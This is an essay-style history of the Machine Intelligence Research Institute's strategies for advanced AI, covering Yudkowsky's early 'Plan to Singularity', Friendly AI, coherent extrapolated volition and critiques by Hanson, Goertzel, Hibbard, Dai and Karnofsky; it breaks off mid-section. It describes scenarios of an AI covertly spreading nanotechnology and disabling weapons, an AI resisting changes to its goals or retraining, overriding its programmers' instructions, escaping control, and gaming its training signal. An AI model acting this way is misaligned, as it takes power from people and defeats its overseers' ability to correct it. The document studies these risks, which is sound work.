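# Strategies for a safe transition to advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: Friendly AI, Task AI and the pivotal act

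## The institute, its first plan and the assumptions behind the later ones

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. For most of its history, the institute has worked on what people should do if they expect that somebody will eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work a human can, and that a badly designed one could kill everybody. Its answer has changed several times. The institute first tried to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It then planned to build a benevolent AI that would shape the whole future, changed its plan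 around 2015 or 2016 to a limited AI that would do one protective job, and since 2023 has campaigned for an international halt.

Much of the argument over these plans took place in public, on mailing lists and blogs. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first mailing list, the Singularitarian list, to March 1999, more than a year before the institute was founded. SL4 followed, named after the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of how much "future shock" a person can take. Yudkowsky later wrote for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and MIRI's history page traces the community blog LessWrong to those posts. So the record of the institute's strategy consists largely of emails, posts and comments, which people wrote quickly and have sometimes remembered differently since.

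### The plan to get there fast

Yudkowsky laid out the first plan in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which also proposed creating the institute. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan was to build a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself to be more intelligent. It would then use the added intelligence for the next redesign, and so on until it passed human ability.

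Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he expected nanotechnology to set off an arms race and then a war that might leave nobody alive. He estimated when each technology would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010 or a little earlier, and guessed 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software). He thought money and programmers could bring AI forward by about ten years, but not uploading, and he set a target of 2010 for AI while hoping for 2005.

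Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any single project to write on a realistic budget, so he wanted other people to do most of the work. The institute would release an open-source programming language and an open-source AI architecture. The first product would be a modest tool to help programmers write and debug code. If it saved companies enough money, an industry would grow up around it, as one had around Linux, and the industry's improvements would flow back to a central seed-AI project. When a version of the seed AI seemed able to improve itself to superintelligence, the institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer and run the AI on it.

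The next stage of the plan gave later critics the most reason to worry. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass through the human range quickly, because a program about as good at programming as the people who wrote it can improve its own code, and the improved program can do so again. Given a small laboratory with a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine, it would develop full nanotechnology in perhaps a couple of days. Its machines would then reproduce unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, and the world would find out only then. He thought it might be best if the matter never became a public policy issue, and that the project should be ready to move to Australia or China if legislators made trouble.

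The plan is detailed but contains little about the AI's goals. The AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," Yudkowsky wrote about the kind of Singularity humanity got. He argued that even people who thought minds that began as humans would turn out nicer than minds that began as programs should not sabotage AI in favour of uploading, because the infighting would make both less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

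Parts of the plan were out of date within months. A note added after July 2000 replaces the open-source industry with a private research team, on the grounds that a better understanding of the technology might make seed AI possible with fewer resources. Later plans kept this revised idea of a small team writing the program that decides the future.

### Why its author gave it up

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) explained the early hurry by an assumption: greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky described how he had come to believe this in essays of 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) he recalled that he had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and had concluded that more of the one must mean more of the other. A second essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), reconstructs a more formal argument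 that he held in 1997. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *V(a)* be how good an action *a* is if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth the same amount, *c*. The expected value of *a* is then

*p · V(a) + (1 − p) · c*

and since the second term is the same for every action, it drops out of any comparison. One may as well act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover what it is, so the thing to do is to build a mind that can. Somebody who objects that the mind would wipe out humanity must hold either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right, in which case building the mind is not wrong.

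The algebra is fine, but the young Yudkowsky assumed without noticing that a mind that finds out what is right will also do it. He had pictured "should" as a kind of force that binds any mind that works it out. Without that force, a superintelligence could know exactly what people mean by "right" and have no inclination to act on it.

Yudkowsky warned in the same essay that he did not trust his memory of these arguments and could not bear to reread his old writings, so his recollection may be unreliable. The 2000 document relies mainly on the nanotechnology deadline. The two accounts are still compatible, since someone who expects any superintelligence to be good has little reason to care which one arrives.

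Yudkowsky's change of mind took about three years. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recounts that he began working full time in 2000 on how to give an AI a morality. He considers his reasons for starting unimportant, because the technical work itself undid his old view. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed at length how to design a benevolent AI, and "Friendly AI" became the institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. But the plan stayed the same. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes how in 2001 he conceded a little at a time and kept finding new justifications for what he already meant to do.

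Yudkowsky broke with his earlier thinking in late 2002, as he described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He asked what his 1997 proposals would have done if anybody had carried them out, and concluded that they would have killed everyone. He had accepted for years that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, but he had never taken seriously the possibility that the Singularity itself could go wrong, or in his words that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

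His reasoning then changed in two ways that outlasted the plan. First, he now thought it irrelevant how his project compared with its rivals, because even the best project in the field can fall short of what the problem requires. Second, he came to see his careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge as worthless, since a person who does not know the rules cannot estimate the penalty for breaking them. He would have been saved only by refusing to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. MIRI dates its turn to this problem, now called alignment, to around 2003.

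Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised the obvious difficulty in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that somebody who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that solving it will take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful project is unlikely to finish first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in finishing sooner with a plan that leaves out what would make the outcome good. I don't see how this answers Legg's objection. If Legg was right about the timing and Yudkowsky about the danger, a careless team will build AGI before the careful one does and everybody will die, unless something holds the careless team back.

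### What the later plans take for granted

The importance of who comes first depends on four assumptions that the institute's later plans share. Most of them appear in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

The first assumption, the orthogonality thesis, replaces the belief that Yudkowsky gave up. It holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Yudkowsky argues for it by describing how such a mind could be built. Suppose a system can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips each possible action would produce. If its answers are fed to a mechanism that always takes the action producing the most paperclips, the result is an agent that pursues paperclips as competently as the system answers questions, and this competence does not push it towards kindness. Yudkowsky adds that human values are too complicated to be captured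 by "make humans happy", and that agents with very different goals will all want matter and energy, so an AI could harm people without hating them.

The next idea is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than us at all such work could design a still better machine. Whether this becomes a runaway process depends on how much new ability each round of improvement produces. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. This pace was manageable because a small fraction of the neutrons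 arrived late. If the same *k* had not depended on those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky claims only that the corresponding number for AI could fall in any of these ranges, not that minds behave like uranium. If returns are poor, an amount of work *w* might yield an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which for a *w* of one million differs from log(*w*) only in the fifth decimal place, so progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If it is well above 1, and the AI can rewrite its own software or buy or steal more computers without waiting for new chip factories, growth is explosive.

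In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years, and he explicitly denied that it requires a takeoff of days, as people often assume. A two-gigahertz processor can run about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. The speed of takeoff matters because it affects the gap between the leader and everybody else.

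The third assumption concerns that gap. It holds that the first project to set off an intelligence explosion may gain a decisive lead, one so large that nobody else can catch up or intervene. The preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could then determine most of what happens afterwards, for good or ill.

The last assumption is that people cannot try again if the first attempt fails. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse. But an agent with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips, and Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to "freeze" once it could improve itself reliably. If the AI also has a decisive lead, the people who notice the error cannot fix it. This assumption depends on the earlier ones. If AI improves slowly, and failures happen in systems that people can still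 switch off, there may be many useful attempts.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson attacked the idea of the decisive lead in late 2008, in an exchange on Overcoming Bias that the institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help to improve other tools and keeps the best ones to itself. It plans to repeat this process in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

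Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a head start on tools that improve tools could ever carry a small group past everyone else, it should have done so here. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson blamed the need for thousands of small insights, rather than some crucial idea that Engelbart had missed. Tools need these insights to work well, and they usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to develop the same way, with no one project getting far ahead. He also listed conditions that make the winner's lead larger or smaller. Leaks of information make it smaller, and Hanson thought they explained why the winners in farming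 and industry were less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, after which no rival form survived.

Yudkowsky accepted most of the list but disputed how AI would score on it. He cared most about what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's tools made his staff somewhat more productive but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could produce a better version of itself. He also pointed out that an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs, and that projects with different values have less reason to share discoveries than Engelbart had with his fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

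In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky developed the point about brains. Farming, science and computers all produced returns, but none of those returns went into bigger or faster human brains, so the growth record of human economies may be a poor guide to a mind that can reinvest in itself. He cited human evolution as evidence that such reinvestment would be productive, since large gains in ability do not seem to have needed exponentially more selection. He called his short statement of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

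The evidence on both sides was thin. Hanson had one case and a handful of historical transitions, Yudkowsky had an inference from hominid fossils, and in 2008 neither could point to an AI that did a noticeable share of AI research. They agreed that the change would be large, and even Hanson's model has the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. They disagreed about whether the gains would be concentrated in one place. If Hanson was right, a small group that hopes to determine the future with its own AI will be one competitor among many, and laws and bargaining will matter as much as they usually do. In Yudkowsky's view, the design of the first system matters more than almost anything else, and a plan that leaves other projects running is incomplete.

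### Three questions for every plan

For that reason, it helps to ask three questions about each plan: who builds the AI, what its builders tell it to do, and what stops everyone else from building a worse one. The answers differ greatly among the institute's own plans. The goal in the second row of the table comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). For the last row, MIRI's 2024 update notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, want smarter, enhanced humans to work out alignment before anyone tries again.

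| Period | Plan | Who builds the AI? | What do its builders tell it to do? | What stops everyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2002 | Reach smarter-than-human AI quickly | At first an open-source industry with the institute at its centre, soon a private team | Improve itself, then decide what to do next | Nanotechnology that the AI spreads around the world |
| About 2003 to 2015 | Friendly AI | The institute, or a group much like it | From 2004: what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree | The AI itself, which gets there first and stays ahead |
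| About 2015 to 2020 | Task AI | One careful project with tight security | A bounded job, after which it stops | The job, which its builders choose for that purpose |
| Since 2023 | International halt | Nobody, until people understand far more, perhaps with enhanced minds | Nothing for now | Governments, by agreement |

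## A Friendly AI that would shape the whole future

From about 2003 the institute planned to build a single AI with goals that were good for humanity, and let it improve itself until no rival could stop it. The institute later called such an AI a Sovereign, because it acts on its own judgement over the long term to steer the world by the values its builders gave it. The builders would begin with a theory of how an AI can rewrite itself and keep the same goals. They would then choose the goals, write a seed AI that has them, and let it improve itself. From then on the AI would protect and guide the world.

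In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky compared building a Friendly AI with the easier job of wiping out the human species. To do the latter, a programmer only has to try designs until some combination of them starts to improve itself, without knowing why it works. Faster computers make this blind search easier every year, but he thought they gave no help to someone who needs to know what the result will do, so anyone trying to build a Friendly AI had limited time.

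### Goals that survive rewriting

An AI that can change its own code can also change its goals. To argue that it would choose not to, Yudkowsky usually used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what the pill would do. An AI that picks actions by their expected results should refuse to change its goals for the same reason. This tendency makes a paperclip-making AI hard to correct, but the plan was to use it in humanity's favour, by building a Friendly AI that would preserve its good goals.

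The story isn't a proof, and in 2011 Yudkowsky said that he couldn't supply one. Part of the trouble was a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an AI changes its code only when it can prove that the change is safe. To approve a successor that reasons the way it does, it has to trust that whatever this way of reasoning proves is true. Write □P for "the system proves P". The AI then needs to accept

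□P → P

for every statement P. Löb showed that a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. A system that proved it for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So an AI of this kind can't vouch for its own reasoning, and it is unclear how it could ever approve an improved copy of itself.

In 2004 Yudkowsky called the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable "relatively straightforward" in theory. He thought the hard part was finding a goal that wouldn't lead the AI to wipe people out as a side effect, and he ranked choosing something nice for the AI to do between the two in difficulty. Seven years later he was working on the stability problem and had no solution, which is a reason to be cautious about his other estimates.

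### The goal system of *Creating Friendly AI*

In 2001, Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, and that continues to do so however intelligent it becomes. He therefore ruled out any design that works only because the AI is limited or believes something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force, so safety had to depend entirely on the AI's goals.

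He explained what he wanted from them with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Dexters favour the right and Sinisters the left, but both want fewer accidents, and each group believes its own rule prevents them. If Dexter programmers tell a traffic AI to keep everybody on the right, it will do so even if the left is safer. If they instead tell it to minimise accidents, it can find out which side is safer, regardless of which side they favour.

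The design applies the same idea to the AI's whole system of goals. Friendliness is the only basic goal, and the AI values other things, including its own survival, only as far as it expects them to serve that goal. It treats its current description of Friendliness as a best guess and what the programmers tell it as evidence. If it finds that a programmer made a typing error or believed something untrue, it discounts the instruction, much as a scientist discounts a reading from a broken thermometer. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would act well even if all its programmers were wrong. If a later researcher wrote a *Creating Friendlier AI* based on a better philosophy, a perfect AI would redesign itself to match.

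An AI with goals like these has a reason to accept correction, which a paperclip maximiser lacks. But until somebody specifies what the AI is supposed to be guessing at, a correction isn't evidence of anything, and the AI can't tell a good one from a bad one. Yudkowsky often summed up Friendliness as, in part, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he admitted that this summary would make sense to other people and not to a young AI.

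### Why a short list of rules would fail

Isaac Asimov's robot stories suggest a simpler approach, a few fixed laws such as a ban on killing people. Yudkowsky understood the appeal of a law without exceptions, since any exception might apply at the wrong moment. Yet even a ban on killing gives doubtful answers when a dying patient asks a doctor for a lethal injection. A request for something harmless can also easily leave out what matters. In a scenario he discussed, somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computers, killing everybody in the process. People who hear this know at once that it is wrong because they draw on a mass of human judgement that nobody wrote into the request.

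He developed the case in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). One danger is that an AI's builders give it the wrong goal. The early communists were idealists who expected their system to make people happy, and they had no Soviet Union to learn from. If they had been able to make communism an AI's goal, the AI would have kept pursuing communism even after their prediction that it would make people happy had failed.

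The builders may also ask for the right thing and get code that does something else. Yudkowsky told a story, which he said might not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs they had held back for testing but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

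This worried him more in an AI than in a tank detector because a growing AI keeps changing its own circumstances. While it is weak, it may be able to satisfy a rule only in the ways its builders intended, so it passes every test. Once it can do much more, it may find a way to satisfy the rule that ruins everything else, even though its goals haven't changed. Adding more rules doesn't help much, because the builders still have to foresee what something cleverer than them will think of.

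The institute's alternative was to write a system that discovers what people would want on reflection, instead of programming a moral theory into it. Nick Tarleton (2010) argued for this approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*.

### What people would want

Yudkowsky's version of that system is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He introduced it with an example about a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by giving him box A. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B.

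In most cases, supplying one missing fact isn't enough to work out what a person would want. CEV is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Thinking faster rules out plans that a person would drop after another week's thought. Yudkowsky illustrated the third condition with Fred, who decides to murder Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the plan, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. The last condition is included because people form their wishes in each other's company, so an AI that extrapolated each person in isolation would get the wrong answer.

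No programmer could write this calculation by hand. The builders would teach a generally intelligent AI to do it using a model of each person's mind, and the AI would keep track of how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of a person's extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.

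The wishes of different people then have to cohere. Coherence increases when more people agree and when their wishes are strong and settled. It decreases when others disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

Suppose, for example, that humanity is a hundred people and the AI is considering whether to remove grief from human nature. Sixty people mildly wish for it, but their wish is muddled, because most of them would hate to feel nothing when a friend dies. Ten are firmly against it and remain so however much the AI extrapolates. The other thirty don't mind either way. Each wish gets a weight from 0 to 1, which is higher if the wish is strong and lower if it is muddled. Yudkowsky gave no formula, so these numbers are invented. The wishes for removing grief total 60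 × 0.1 = 6 and the wishes against total 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the AI leaves grief alone.

Suppose the ten also want the AI to make everybody mourn their dead for a year, and the sixty mildly object. The totals are again 9 and 6, but this time the larger total shouldn't win, so the AI does nothing here either. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and he required more consensus for steering people into a particular future than for keeping them out of one.

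This asymmetry was his main protection against a superintelligence that does bizarre things in humanity's name. In his example, people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. The AI shouldn't then fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might well stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation as a whole becomes too chaotic, the young AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

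But "yes" and "no" are not always easy to tell apart. Suppose people disagree about a drug that dulls grief. One side says no to the drug, and the other says no to anyone interfering with its use. An AI that checks carefully for "no" will find it on both sides, and if it doesn't intervene, it has in practice sided with the people who take the drug.

Yudkowsky deliberately left open what the world would look like afterwards. In 2001 he mentioned one possible future in which an AI acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. By June 2004 he was telling the SL4 list that people shouldn't picture an independent AI that tries to satisfy humanity from outside. He wrote that if the AI worked, switching it on would put an approximation of humanity's joint volition into effect, and that volition might rewrite the AI or replace it. He also had a political reason to include everyone's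 wishes, since people would then have less motive to fight over who writes the program.

### Training an AI on happiness

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed what he thought was a more direct approach, which was to give AIs emotions instead of laws. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what those machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Nobody would have to define happiness or model the mind of everyone alive.

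Yudkowsky had outlined his reply in 2004, when he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In the 2008 chapter he applied this to Hibbard's proposal. A weak AI looks benevolent because it can only get smiles by pleasing people, but an AI that can build things out of molecules has an easier way to produce whatever its recogniser classifies as a smile.

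Hibbard objected that this assumed a very poor recogniser. He argued that by the time anybody can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build one that reads people better than people do and won't mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human. Yudkowsky answered in his essay *Magical Categories* (2008) that any set of examples fits many different categories, which differ in situations that no example covers, so an AI can be accurate on the examples and still learn the wrong category. The AI may understand perfectly well what people mean by happiness and still pursue the category that its training gave it.

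Hibbard was right that the smiley faces are a crude illustration, but the objection holds without them. An AI could alter a person's brain to make them permanently cheerful. That person would have a real, smiling face, and a very accurate recogniser might give it the highest score. Hibbard could add such cases to the training as they come up, but this works only while the AI lets people retrain it. By Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi's pill, the AI would have a reason to refuse.

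### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had more sympathy with the project than most critics. An AGI researcher himself, he had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in years. In October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which attacked the claim that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably kill everybody. He wrote that nobody at the institute had set out the argument clearly, so he reconstructed it himself. In his version, an advanced AGI would probably improve itself very fast, and the resulting mind would probably come from the vast majority of possible minds that don't fit well with human values. Because these values are complex and fragile, the argument went, such a mind wouldn't keep humans around.

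Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense given the premises, but he rejected them. He argued that engineers don't pick a mind at random, and that an AGI that people design and teach would probably end up with values much closer to theirs. He also doubted that anybody could prove a design Friendly in advance, and expected a useful theory of AGI ethics to come from building early AGIs and experimenting with them.

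The point about random minds is weaker than it seems, because Yudkowsky's careless builder of 2004 keeps whatever designs work, and whether a design works has little to do with whether it is kind. Teaching might make up for this, but the tank story is about how teaching goes wrong without anybody noticing. Goertzel's proposal to experiment is harder to answer. If early AGIs stay weak for years, researchers can study them and fix what they find, and the institute's demand for a finished theory looks excessive. If one of the first escapes its makers' control, they never get to use what they learned. So the disagreement depends on the speed of improvement, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had failed to settle two years before. Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was also fair at the time, since Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* came out only in 2013.

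### Whether the wishes would agree

Even if everything technical works, CEV has a problem, because nothing in the proposal guarantees that people's wishes would converge. People who knew every fact and had all the time they needed might still want different things. Some might choose a life of uninterrupted artificial pleasure, which others would find a horrible waste of a future.

The usual reply is that they don't need to match exactly. People who would choose very different lives may all want to prevent torture, and the AI acts only where their wishes overlap. Yudkowsky also required the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's volition proved too chaotic.

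But if the AI shuts itself down safely, every other project is still running, and nothing stops the next one from building an AI that kills everybody. The plan relied on the Friendly AI to prevent this. It may need very little agreement to do so, since hardly anybody wants to be killed by a stranger's AI, and Yudkowsky thought that ruling out a narrow disaster required the least consensus. The doubt about coherence is therefore a stronger objection to having the AI guide humanity than to having it protect humanity.

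People's extrapolated wishes might also cohere on something that living people would hate. A superintelligence would presumably know thousands of facts that would change people's minds. Extrapolated humanity might want to close factory farms, dismantle most governments or forbid things that parents now do to their children. Yudkowsky thought that between humans, a person who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the last word. He didn't extend this to the AI. His preference for "no" over "yes" gives limited protection, because closing a farm and abolishing a government can both count as saying "no" to something.

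Yudkowsky considered the 2004 essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. He thought he had confused CEV as the process an AI should start from with CEV as a description of a pleasant world. The distinction helps with the last worry only if the process can be trusted to replace itself with something people could live under. The builders would have to decide whether to trust it before they switched the AI on. Whether a small team could ever know enough to make that decision was a separate dispute.

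### Who was going to build it

People who followed the institute for years still disagree about whether it meant to build this AI itself. The 2004 essay indicates fairly clearly that it did. Yudkowsky called CEV part of his "current plans" and imagined that "we" would get the funding, find the people, solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else hastily built an AI.

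Yudkowsky says this even more plainly in a video from which Eli Tyre, a LessWrong writer, transcribed two passages. In one, he describes his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. In the other, he says that the institute exists because somebody has to build a Friendly AI if there is to be one: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The video first went online in 2011, but Tyre didn't know when it was recorded, so it may show an earlier view. Still, when Yudkowsky described his long-term intentions in 2011, they ended with finishing the theory, implementing it and running the AI.

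The institute's public description of itself was more modest. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe and listed its activities as research, education and conferences. This is compatible with the video, because an organisation that has no theory yet has nothing to build and will spend its time on research and on finding people.

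In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, published *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*. In a sentence quoted in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025), he wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about Friendly AI being created by MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent". Muehlhauser also reported a new mission statement, under which the institute would do research, raise awareness and advise others, and would implement a smarter-than-human intelligence itself only "as necessary". This kept the option open without committing the institute to it. The wording about Yudkowsky suggests that Muehlhauser saw a difference between the founder's expectation and the organisation's policy.

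That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and others. According to a machine-written timeline in the comments under Dai's post, Yudkowsky had little hope of influencing an unrelated AGI project thirty years later, and preferred to gather people who would build the AI themselves and design it for safety from the start. This fits the June post, but adds little evidence because the timeline is machine-written.

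Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, first described it in his 2025 post as a plan to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, objected. He said that, as he understood it, the plan had always been to make technical progress on alignment, build a field around it, and help the people in charge make saner decisions. Habryka accepted that the institute thought about what a very powerful AI should do, but he saw a huge difference between telling others what to do with such an AI and planning to seize the world oneself. He couldn't rule out that MIRI had planned to seize the world, but he objected to people treating it as common knowledge.

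Habryka's experience begins around 2015, when the institute was already moving to a different plan, so it is little evidence about the years before. For those years, the documents support Dai on the main point. Yudkowsky intended the institute, or a group much like it, to build the AI, and he said so in public. The documents don't show that everyone at the institute shared this intention, and from 2013 its formal mission made building the AI conditional. None of the documents describes an attempt to write the AI. After the exchange, Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI" and dated the plan to around 2013. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to take part in building such an AI and had the most influence there.

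## Whether a small team could know its design was safe

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Even if a small team had found a design that would have done everything it hoped, he says, the team could never have been sure enough of the design to switch it on. He expects defenders to say that nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case it was easy. He answers that good arguments against the plan were available at the time and didn't depend on how hard the technical problem was.

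Two of those arguments, about the world's consent and the power the plan would give a few people, apply to any group that acts alone. The other three are that the plan would build disputed philosophy into a machine, that a small team couldn't find every hidden flaw, and that the plan drew other people into the race. Dai knew cryptography well, and experts in that field have often been wrong about what is safe.

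### Philosophy that becomes permanent

The builders of a Friendly AI have to take a position on questions that philosophers still argue about. These include metaethics (what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true), how a rational agent should make decisions, and what makes somebody the same person over time. CEV leaves many moral questions to humanity's extrapolated wishes, but somebody still has to define the extrapolation.

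In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai wrote that philosophers have made progress on many problems but agree on a final answer to almost none. A Friendly AI might still make its builders' answers permanent. Dai therefore took the outside view, judging the project by how similar projects have gone. He quoted Yudkowsky's rule that this works best for problems with similar causes, where people tend to be too optimistic and often run into unforeseen trouble.

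One commenter thought this made philosophy look worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once it is solved and becomes a science. Dai replied that people could generally check proposed answers to those problems with a proof or an experiment, which didn't seem to be true of the philosophical questions involved in Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion. Dai pointed out that whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, has a yes-or-no answer and is still hard. Yudkowsky also thought he could infer little about his own chances from the failures of academic philosophers, because they worked in ways he would never consider. He would have been more worried if somebody like the computer scientist Gary Drescher, whose thinking he considered close to his own, had failed.

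Dai was afraid that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that Yudkowsky would fail and waste his donors' money. He gave the examples of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction), whose originators had all missed problems that others found later. Yudkowsky's low opinion of academic philosophy doesn't answer this worry, because he could be right that most philosophers are confused and still be wrong himself.

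Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked with the institute, doubted that the builders needed these answers. He thought they could aim for machines that pursue what people would choose if they thought for longer, and that leave their human owners in control and able to change course. He argued that people often achieve things they can't formally define, and that since there are usually many ways to reach a goal, it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step. Dai thought keeping the owners "in control" was also a hard problem, because an AGI will inevitably influence which options people have and what they choose.

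Christiano's reply works better for an AI that leaves the large decisions to people than for a Sovereign, which has to make them. Dai seems to have partly accepted this. In 2025 he said he would put less weight on metaethics in an argument against the institute's later plan for a limited AI, although that AI would still depend on a theory of how to make decisions.

### Karnofsky's hundred reviewers

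If the team can't trust its own judgement, it might ask other people to check its work. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, and a LessWrong user later reposted its first objection as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built an extremely powerful AGI and had a formal argument, which it believed was airtight, that the AGI's utility function (its measure of how good each outcome is) was Friendly. He also supposed that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still thought that switching the AGI on would have a more than 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring.

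He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. To illustrate his thinking, he quoted a comment in which Dai compared the plan with cryptography. Cryptographers prove that their schemes are secure, but some schemes turn out to be insecure because the proof contains a mistake or the definition of "secure" leaves out something that matters. These errors still happened after decades of research, and Dai expected proving anything about an AGI to be much harder.

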